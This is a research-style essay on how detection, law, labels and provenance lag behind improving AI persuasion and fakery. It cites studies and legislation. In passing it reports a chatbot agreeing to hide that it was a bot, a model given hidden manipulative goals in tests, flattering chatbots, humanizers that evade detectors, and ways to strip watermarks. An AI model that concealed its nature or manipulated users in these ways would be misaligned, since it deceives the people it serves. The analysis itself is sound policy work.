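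They looked for words that AI uses often, such as "testament" and "crucial", but also for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. These broader patterns are harder to edit out than a single word and may last longer. People who edit AI text every day also keep learning what to look for, because they see a new model's patterns as soon as it comes out.

However, o1-pro came out in the middle of the study, and one of the five readers went from catching at least 87% of AI articles to catching 17%, and caught none of the o1-pro articles rewritten to sound human. Russell and colleagues think this reader relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. The other four still caught at least 90% of the ordinary o1-pro articles, partly by looking more closely at what made a text sound human. The study also can't show how most frequent users would do, because the five were chosen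 for having a background similar to that of an early top performer, and all three models are now old.

A majority vote among readers helps as long as they make different mistakes. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99% of the time. If all five rely on the same cue and a new model stops producing it, they make the same mistakes and voting doesn't help.

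Researchers have also tried to produce such skill with short lessons.

- In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study of 184 people, training raised accuracy by 3.69 points but made people worse at recognising real faces.
- Kamali and colleagues gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson in 2024. Their accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, mostly because they stopped rejecting real photographs.
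- Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons with 1,200 Americans. The best raised detection of fake images by up to 13 points without reducing trust in real ones.

Training people to spot fakes reduces their mistakes overall only if fakes are common enough. Kamali and colleagues cite earlier training that improved accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points and reduced it on real faces by 5. In a test with equal numbers of each, overall accuracy clearly improves. With 100 fakes among 1,000 images, people would catch about 20 more fakes but reject 45 more real images, so they would make more mistakes than before.

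The benefits of training can last for weeks or months. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites a training programme whose effect lasted at least 20 days. Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants after five months and found no significant decline, even on images they had not seen before. Their lessons included practice questions with explanations, which may have helped people remember.

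Guo and colleagues retested people after five months with the same generators, so their result shows that people can remember a cue that long but not whether it still works on newer generators. OpenAI took seven months to replace one version of GPT-4o with a more persuasive one, so people may still remember a cue after the model they learned it from has been replaced. To stay accurate, people probably need new examples with every major release, which few schools or employers could keep providing.

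### Automated detectors

Detection software can be retrained more easily than people, and it now works very well on text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Out of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. At those rates, if one text in ten is by AI, a text that Gemini flags is about 99.9% likely to be AI-made. One member of the team works for the company that makes Pangram, but independent tests have found similarly few false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the previous version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

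Detection has improved along with generation. On a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2, from 2025, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. As readers' favourite cues stopped working, newer models became better than most readers at recognising AI text. People mocked *Granta*'s method in May, but it would be fairly reasonable with the models available in December.

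Detectors still have three weaknesses.

The same version of Pangram caught only 71% of AI texts in languages other than English.

AI text can also get past detectors if it is first run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to evade detection. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written versions of 642 research abstracts through one humanizer. Afterwards, the detectors Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. Desai and colleagues did not report how well the newer detectors work against that program.

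Detection is hardest when a person writes a text with some help from AI. When Karr and colleagues had a model improve the wording of human abstracts, detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the period. They flagged none of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but between 9% and 15% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of these later writers had probably used AI, and others may write in a style that detectors now classify as AI. A university that punished every student whose work was flagged would punish honest students who had asked a chatbot to fix their grammar, and it would miss cheats who had paid for a humanizer.

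Schools can reduce false alarms by acting only on a detector's strongest verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined essays from before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly written by people. GPTZero rarely labelled them "AI", but the false alarm rate was about ten times higher when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were also counted.

Detectors for images are much less reliable. Kamali and colleagues report that leading open-source detectors had F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.77 on a collection of fakes that had circulated online in 2024. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector would score 1. Cropping or compressing an image, as social media sites routinely do, makes these detectors less accurate. They also often miss images from a kind of generator they were not trained on, just as a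 person who counts fingers can miss fakes from a generator that draws hands correctly.

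## Rules written for one generation of AI

Laws, like detection cues, can go out of date because they describe the AI that existed when they were written, and developers then release something different. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) describes the general difficulty, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, because legislatures are often gridlocked, agencies find it hard to revise their own rules, and courts are slow. As a result, some technologies are governed by obsolete rules and others by none. If the problem is worse for AI than it was for print and radio, that supports premise 5.

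David Collingridge described a different problem in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem need different solutions. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 2022 it still would not have known how chatbots would affect elections ten years later. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, disagrees and calls the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem".

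*Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that Collingridge stressed a sequence in which people are first ignorant of a technology's effects and later lose control of it. With AI, both problems can occur at the same time. Hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT when OpenAI released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, so the product was hard to withdraw even before outsiders had measured how persuasive the new version was.

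### Texas and the deepfake video

Texas was among the first American states to pass a law against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, intending to harm a candidate or influence the result. The video must appear to show a real person doing something they never did, and its maker must have intended to deceive. The penalty is up to a year in jail, according to television station KEYT.

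In 2019 a convincing fake took skill and time to make, and the famous examples were videos. Texas legislators seem to have pictured a single clip that appears too late for its victim to reply. An earlier draft of their law covered only video "created with artificial intelligence". They removed that phrase, so a prosecutor does not have to prove which software made a clip. But the final law covered only video. The January 2024 call that used a clone of Biden's voice was audio, so the law would not have applied to the same call made to Texan voters.

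Fakes also became easy enough to make that political groups could release them months before an election. Shamy (2026) reports in *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* that a consultancy made an award-winning fake of one candidate in a single day. In June 2026 a conservative group released six AI-made advertisements about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, including one in which he appears to wear a dress and sing about transgender children. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that the advertisements had gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June, more than four months before the vote.

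That September, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a police complaint under the law about two AI videos of her that Dan Patrick, the Republican incumbent, had posted (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*). She filed it 45 days before election day but exactly 30 days before in-person early voting began, and argued that the early voting date meant the law covered the videos. Patrick's spokesman replied that the videos were obvious parodies and that the campaign had published nothing within the 30 days. The videos disappeared from Patrick's account the day after the complaint, so the law may have had some effect even though its wording gave him two defences.

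Legislators tried to fix the Texas election law in 2025. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* lists proposals to remove the 30-day limit, require disclosure of AI and let candidates ask courts to block misleading advertisements. None became law. A disclosure bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

In the same session, however, the legislature fixed a nearly identical flaw in Texas's ban on sexual deepfakes, which had also covered only video. Reason Foundation's *Texas amends non-consensual sexual deepfake law to include images* explains how legislators extended the ban. They could evidently update a law quickly when they agreed on what it should forbid. The election law seems to have stayed out of date mainly because they disagreed about satire and political speech, and slower technological change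 would not have resolved that disagreement.

Most other states chose labels over bans. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) reports that 31 states had laws on election deepfakes by June 2026, and 28 of them required disclosure. By early September, researchers had counted at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI. About seven in ten carried no disclosure, though many of those may have been legal. The article also describes experiments with 7,579 Americans in which warning labels made people less likely to believe misleading AI images. Labels that only identified an image as AI-made did little to change whether people would share it.

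### California's undisclosed bots

California's bot law took effect in July 2019. It covers automated accounts whose posts are all or nearly all "not the result of a person". Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example. The law prohibits using such an account to deceive Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the law.

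Most bots of that time followed scripts, and a few questions would expose them. *AB 410* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to update the law, says that even five years earlier the idea of a chatbot passing for a human would have seemed absurd. It then describes a customer service bot from Bland AI that readily agreed to hide from a patient that it was a machine, in a mock call from a skin clinic. The 2019 law would not apply to a clinic that used such a bot only to collect medical information, because the clinic would be neither selling anything nor seeking votes.

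The California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025) would have required every bot that people could reasonably mistake for a human to identify itself and answer truthfully when asked. A committee shelved the bill on 29 August 2025.

Better chatbots also changed the legal argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a duty on all bots would violate the constitutional right to free speech. That objection was stronger when bots recited scripts, because a person had written every line. According to the committee's analysis, nobody chooses a language model's words in the same way, so its replies may deserve less protection. On that view, the newer chatbots made the old rule too narrow, but they also made a broader rule easier to defend in court.

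Even the broader rule would have dealt only with concealment. It would have helped someone who mistakes a spam account for a neighbour, but not a voter who asks a chatbot about the county council and already knows it is a machine.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most AI products did a single task, such as sorting job applications. The draft therefore set duties according to each product's intended use. ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, had no single intended use, and negotiators spent much of 2023 adding rules for "general-purpose" models. The law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents.

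The EU has since amended the Act, delaying some duties and adding two bans. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Part of the Act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain kinds of manipulation | Applies since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | Apply since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December to older ones |
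| Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or intimate images without consent | Apply since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including systems meant to influence how people vote | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |

The dates for marking come from the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and the dates for the new bans come from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

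The long delay applies to the high-risk duties, the part of the Act closest to the 2021 design. Cooley, another law firm, says the main reason is that the technical standards companies were to follow were late. December 2027 will be 80 months after the Commission's proposal. A company that updated its model every seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would have released eleven new versions in that time.

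The ban on manipulation should stay relevant for longer, because it does not depend on how a system works. It covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A shopping assistant that steers someone to a worse novel is very unlikely to qualify. Slanted advice to a million voters is harder to classify, because no single voter is harmed much.

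Marking also has an advantage over visible signs of AI because developers add the mark on purpose, so it does not disappear by accident as models improve. It is a simple form of provenance, a verifiable record of where content came from and how it was changed. But someone who runs an open model can switch the marking off, and paraphrasing a text can erase a mark hidden in its wording.

### A telephone law that still worked

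An American law from 1991 covered voice cloning better than most newer rules did. It restricted telephone calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called. Artificial voices at the time were flat and mechanical. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a cloned voice is also an artificial voice, so the law applied without another vote in Congress.

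The wording lasted because it described what the person answering the phone hears, without specifying how a machine produces it. Early broadcasting law, which dealt with interference between stations, lasted for a similar reason.

However, an agency can only reinterpret the existing words of a law, and the 1991 law does not cover a chatbot in an app. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, trial courts also do not have to accept the FCC's reading of that law. The FCC fined the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million, but under a separate law against disguising the number a call comes from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

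### How much older law covers

Some critics of new AI laws think existing laws are nearly enough. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that laws against fraud, forgery and defamation already apply to deepfakes. The Federal Election Commission reasoned similarly in 2024 when it declined to write new rules on AI in campaign advertisements. It said the existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

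The argument is good for some harms and poor for others.

| Harm | Older law that applies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice gets a parent to send money | Fraud | The police cannot find the caller |
| A fake video shows a candidate confessing to a bribe | Defamation | The court rules after the election |
| A shop's chatbot secretly favours sponsored books | Consumer protection | Shoppers never learn of its instructions |
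| A chatbot gives a voter thirty true facts, all on one side | Usually none | |

A law written for AI could offer a faster remedy for the case in the second row. But few people would want a court to punish the one-sided true statements in the last row, since campaign leaflets consist mostly of them. The Texas and California laws don't cover such statements either. Those laws deal with fakery and concealment, and would apply equally to a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind. Legislators have done little about rising persuasive capability, the subject of premise 3. The AI Act's ban on manipulation comes closest, but it covers only cases involving significant harm.

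### Company rules on persuasion

AI companies have also written rules about how persuasive a model can be. Under a framework it published in 2023, OpenAI rated each of its leading models on persuasion and three other risks, and promised not to release one that it still rated "high" after adding safeguards. In April 2025, less than a month after it released the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said it would deal with the risk through its guidelines for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these measures limits how persuasive the next model can be, though they may limit what customers do with it.

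Five months later, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

The company then tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine studies on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either read one-sided information cards or talked with the model for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal in these conversations, with instructions either to use particular manipulative tactics or not to deceive the participant. Afterwards everyone rated their view again and could act on it, including by committing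 money.

The model could change both beliefs and behaviour. The results varied by subject and country, and how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

A company can have software count manipulative tactics in every new model's transcripts within hours, whereas measuring changes of mind takes thousands of people. But if the number of tactics doesn't predict changes of mind, as the finding about tactics suggests, the quick test cannot replace the slow one. Testing is also limited by ethics, because the AI Act bans manipulation only when it causes, or probably would cause, significant harm, and researchers cannot inflict such harm on volunteers to find out whether a model would cause it.

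### Neutral wording, movable thresholds and expiry dates

One remedy for outdated rules is to stop naming specific technologies. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 556* proposed replacing "deep fake video" with "artificially generated media", a term that includes images and audio. Principles-based regulation, the subject of a chapter by Marchant and Carter (2011), goes further. Legislators state a goal, such as not misleading voters, and leave regulators and courts to apply it to each new product.

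Broadly worded rules also cover harmless cases. FIRE gives the example of Jennifer Wexton, a congresswoman who addressed the House of Representatives in an AI-generated voice because a disease had weakened her own. Using that voice in a Texas campaign advertisement would probably have been a crime under the bills then before the state legislature.

American courts are also hostile to broad limits on political speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, and TribTalk's *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts* (2019) predicted that the Texas law would fail on similar grounds. Nobody has confirmed that prediction, but in 2024 the state's highest criminal court struck down a neighbouring subsection on campaign messages that misstate their source, according to the Texan prosecutors' association (TDCAA, 2024). The same year,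 a federal judge blocked a new Californian law on election deepfakes, calling it "a blunt tool" (The Washington Times, 2024). Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that a related law was later struck down. The Texas law's narrow wording makes it easy to evade but may also give it a chance of surviving in court.

A second remedy is to let regulators change the threshold without a new law. The European Commission can move the 10²⁵ threshold and can also designate smaller models as risky. But it is unclear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. If the purpose is to identify the few most advanced models, the Commission must keep raising it, perhaps fivefold a year at the recent pace of growth. If the purpose is to catch dangerous models, the Commission should lower it, because developers keep finding ways to get the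 same capability from less computation.

For persuasion the threshold misses a good deal. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training text. Meta trained its Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion fragments, so

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations,

or 7% of the threshold. Yet this small model became at least as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o once a reward model chose its replies. Choosing replies happens after training and adds nothing to the total. A developer who wanted to avoid the rule could also stop training just short of the line.

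A third possibility is to give laws expiry dates, which fits Collingridge's advice to worry less about predicting a technology's effects and to make decisions that are easy to reverse. If the Texas law had expired after four years, legislators would have had to choose in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, whether to renew or revise it. The failed reforms of 2025 suggest a real danger that they might have let it lapse instead, since people who want no rule at all need only delay until a law expires. Expiry dates therefore work best for rules that do more harm than good when they are out of date, such as blanket bans, and worst for basic protections.

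### Limits tied to capability

Rules could instead refer to what a model can do, so that they apply to each generation however it is built. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

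Suppose a model reads a three-word sentence and gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together these make 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so its perplexity is 4. The model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. In general,

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

and a lower figure means better prediction. The measure is cheap, needs no human volunteers and gives a single number for any model that reports its probabilities.

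Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could, for example, make a model worse at predicting the test texts without affecting its other abilities. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

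His objections are especially strong for persuasion. The improvement in GPT-4o came from post-training, so it might not have shown up under a limit on perplexity. Such a limit could even speed up similar gains by making post-training more attractive.

A limit based on persuasion tests would be more direct, but a company could game that too. GPT-5's result nearly halved under different instructions, so a developer that chose the instructions could make its model look far less persuasive. Outside testers would have to look for the most persuasive instructions, in more than one country and on more than one subject. Such testing is slow and expensive, though a company could do it before each major release if its rivals had to do the same.

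### Slowing development

Companies could slow AI development as an alternative to faster rulemaking. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model on general text, so that it could improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

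The estimate covers dangerous capabilities in general. The effect on persuasion could be even smaller, because post-training can improve existing models in the meantime. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That pause may matter more for influence, because an unreleased model can persuade only people in the company's tests.

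Under the adaptation-lag formula, a single delay has only a small, temporary effect. In the earlier example, a gain of 3 units a year kept the lag at 12. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the medium would gain about 0.35 units less that year and the lag would fall to 11.65. It would then gradually return towards 12 as progress resumed at the old rate. Cutting the gain to 2 units a year would eventually bring the lag down to 8 and keep it there, but one company cannot achieve that while its rivals continue at the old pace.

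## Which lessons from earlier media survive

Customs and laws fell behind technology long before AI. The American sociologist William Ogburn called this "cultural lag" in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). He argued that machines and other material things usually change first, and the habits, beliefs and laws around them take years to adjust. For example, American factories filled with dangerous machinery from about 1870, but states began to pass lasting compensation laws for injured workers only around 1910. Ogburn also expected inventions to come ever faster, because each new one gives inventors more to combine.

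### Chasing a target that moves

The adaptation-lag formula puts Ogburn's idea into numbers. In the earlier example, a medium began 12 units ahead and people closed a quarter (*k*) of the lag each year. They nearly caught up if the medium never changed, but if it gained 3 units a year (*g*), they stayed 12 units behind (*g*/*k*). The table adds a medium whose capability grows by 25% a year (3 units in the first year, 3.75 in the second and so on).

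| Years since arrival | Fixed medium | Steady gains | Accelerating gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 12 | 56 |
| 20 | under 0.1 | 12 | 520 |

With steady gains, the medium takes four years to gain 12 units, so people are always ready for the medium as it was four years earlier. In general, they are 1/*k* years behind, however large the gains are. A four-year lag hardly mattered with the hand press, but for a product that changes every seven months, as GPT-4o did, it amounts to about seven versions.

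If the medium's gains accelerate, the lag grows without limit but settles at a constant share of the medium's capability. If capability grows by a fraction *s* each year, that share is *s*/(*s* + *k*), which is one half in this example. People are then about three years behind, slightly less than when gains are steady, but the medium changes far more in each of those years.

Persuasion looks more like the steady case so far. Scale adds about 1.1 points a year even if computation grows fivefold annually, and gains on a 100-point scale cannot accelerate for long. Some other capabilities have a natural limit. Voice cloning, for example, reaches its limit when listeners can no longer tell the clone from the real voice, and stays fixed after that.

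The formula also assumes that people keep the preparation they have gained. But someone who learned to spot AI images by counting fingers lost that preparation when image generators got better at drawing hands. The test for each lesson from older media is therefore whether it would still work if the medium changed next month.

### Learning the tricks

People learned to recognise advertisers' sales tactics, and many lawmakers hope that people will become similarly wary once they know they are dealing with AI. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot.

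Knowing that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how much it persuades. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the label had no significant effect, although nearly everyone told that the author was an AI believed it. Some older experiments did find a penalty for AI. In one described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, people rated arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label, but such ratings don't show whether the arguments changed people's minds.

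Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the EU's approach on 1,500 British adults just before the rule took effect. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and only the on-screen notice varied.

| Notice | Shift in attitude (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

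People learned nothing new from the plain label, since at least 98% of each group knew they were talking to a chatbot. The fuller notice quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and its instruction to hide its aim. People who read this notice argued back more and became less tolerant of the campaign's methods, so few campaigns are likely to volunteer one.

A general warning about a chatbot's behaviour may not reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people, who discussed real quarrels from their lives with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less, but were about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends. Unlike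 the disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, the banner didn't reveal what the chatbot was trying to do. People may also be less inclined to resist being told that a quarrel was somebody else's fault.

Labeling a chatbot as AI could make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others thought they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against their view. People who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many of them saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI's position was fixed. But arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, which makes that view harder to change.

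According to Tomaino, the AI label lost this advantage when participants heard that the AI could change its mind, when they aimed to persuade it, and when they received a one-way message. The last of these fits the result from Gallegos and colleagues, who used one-way messages. The British experiment fits too, because a label cannot change how people treat a chatbot they have already recognised.

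PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as AI, which is harder to reconcile with Tomaino's study. The subject may explain the difference, because it is easy to think of a reason to exercise in the evening, but few people can answer detailed evidence about a supposed plot, even if they want to argue.

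Arguing with a language model will not necessarily correct it. According to MIT Sloan, when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's answer to a business problem, it defended the answer harder the more they pushed. MIT Sloan advises checking answers outside the chat.

Knowing what a persuader wants remains useful even when a new model replaces the tricks people had learned to recognize, so this part of the lesson can survive a change of generation. But it depends on somebody revealing the aim truthfully, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such notices and stop reacting. No one knows how the protection would change as models become more persuasive. A notice that halved the effect of every model would remain useful, but one that always subtracted about 7 points would matter less as models improved.

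### Checking who is speaking

Newspaper readers who could not judge a report themselves could still decide whether to trust the paper that printed it. They could identify the source by its masthead and printer's name, though pirates forged both. Provenance standards try to give digital files a similar way to identify their source. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

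1. A camera or editing program records facts about an image, such as the device, the time and any edits.
2. It calculates a "hash", a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the image.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key.
4. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the hash still fits.

Checking an image's cryptographic signature depends much less on the state of image generation than spotting fakes by counting fingers does. A better image generator does not help anyone forge a signature, though AI that became good at breaking codes might.

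The usefulness of signing images depends on how many people adopt it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are AI-made and unsigned. If 5% of the 900 real ones carry signatures, 955 images are unsigned and about 10% of those are fake, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. If 90% of the real images carry signatures, only 190 are unsigned, and 53% of those are fake. Until adoption is that high, a signature is mainly useful for proving that an image is real. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (Kodera, 2026) describes the purpose of C2PA, a signing standard, as shifting from exposing fakes to authenticating real footage, with wartime Ukraine as a leading example. Japanese broadcasters, however, cannot yet send C2PA signatures over the air.

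Large companies have been joining C2PA. OpenAI announced in May 2024, in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, that it was joining the steering committee, and it now offers a public verification tool. TikTok took a seat in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

Much of the labelling that people see is weaker. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Google and Meta also label AI images by reading standard caption and credit fields that carry no signature. Anyone with ordinary software can edit these fields. *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* (Vít) describes photographers whose real pictures are labelled "Made with AI" when they upload them. Signed records can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer used its multiple-exposure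 mode to get a valid signature on an image that the camera had not taken.

Text needs a different method, because copying and pasting it drops any attached record. In one common design for a text watermark, software secretly divides the vocabulary in half and nudges the model towards words from the first half. An ordinary 200-word passage would contain about 100 such words, and a marked one might contain 130. Fewer than one human passage in 50,000 would reach 130 by chance. If someone rewrote half the marked passage, the count would fall to about 115, which roughly one human passage in 50 would reach. Developers can keep adding the mark when they change models, but a determined editor can remove it.

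Provenance can also harm honest people. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A film-maker installs C2PA software because her distributors require it, and enters her name and email address during installation. She later captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously, but the file may identify her. Masnick also objects to Anthropic's watermarks on text, because they treat someone who needs help with English the same as someone trying to deceive.

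*Unia każe oznaczać treści AI* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) notes that a certificate can record an image's history but cannot show what the image means. In March 2026 a Republican advertisement depicted James Talarico reading out his old tweets and adding fond remarks that he never made. The article reports that a small caption in the corner identified the advertisement as AI-generated.

Calling back is the simplest source check. If a relative rings in distress and asks for money, the listener hangs up and dials the number they already have. A criminal who has cloned the relative's voice usually doesn't control that number. The method works equally well however good the clone is, though it fails if the criminal has hijacked the number or if the listener panics and doesn't hang up. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong doubted an emailed request for a secret payment,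 but sent about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues removed those doubts. A call to head office would probably have stopped the payment.

Regular readers came to know from a newspaper's masthead how far to trust it, and what they learned stayed useful because newspapers usually changed slowly. A chatbot's name is a less reliable guide because the model behind it can change quickly. GPT-4o kept its name in March 2025 while becoming more persuasive, and the newer version made a larger share of inaccurate claims when arguing a case. Someone who had tested the old version extensively would have needed to test the new one as well. Checking who is speaking remains useful even when the speaker changes quickly, but relying on the speaker's record works only if people keep testing it.

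### Rival persuaders

If two campaigns use the same chatbot on the same voters, improvements in it largely cancel out. The difference between the sides' chatbots is what matters. If one side were a year behind, its chatbot would be 1.1 points weaker at the pace of gains from scale, or more than 5 points weaker at the pace of improvement between the two GPT-4o versions.

A side without AI would be even worse off. In the 2026 contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Most of AI's effect later faded, but an election held that week would have taken place before then.

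Older media didn't guarantee equal access either. In 1933 the Nazis took over German radio and their opponents lost it. But two newspapers with similar presses would stay evenly matched for years, while the next model release may give one of two campaigns with similar chatbots an advantage. The lesson about equal access depends partly on the technology staying stable. Cheap models could narrow the gap, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models might help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals.

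Even if campaigns had equal access to AI models, developers would still have a great deal of power because they decide which positions their models will argue for. A company whose model wrote persuasive arguments for only one side of a referendum could tilt the vote, even if both campaigns paid the same price. Printers could also refuse a pamphlet, but there were usually many other printers to try.

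Competing newspapers sat next to each other on a stand, but a conversation with a chatbot is private, so the opposing side may never see the arguments it needs to answer.

### The hours in a day

Attention is the one limit that no improvement in a medium can remove. Better persuaders can take attention from each other, but they cannot all get more of it. The conversations in the 2026 contests typically took 14 minutes. If 100 campaigns each had one such conversation with the same voter, that voter would spend more than 23 hours talking to them.

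Hackenburg and colleagues add that digital platforms control who can contact whom, and they expect platforms to tighten their checks as AI improves. Limited attention hampers people who correct a claim as well as those who make it, since the correction has to compete with the original claim for people's time. Faster chatbots may also produce more facts than anyone can evaluate.

The lesson protects people mainly from strangers, so it does little for someone who already spends an hour a day with an assistant and asks it about the news.

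### How much time there is

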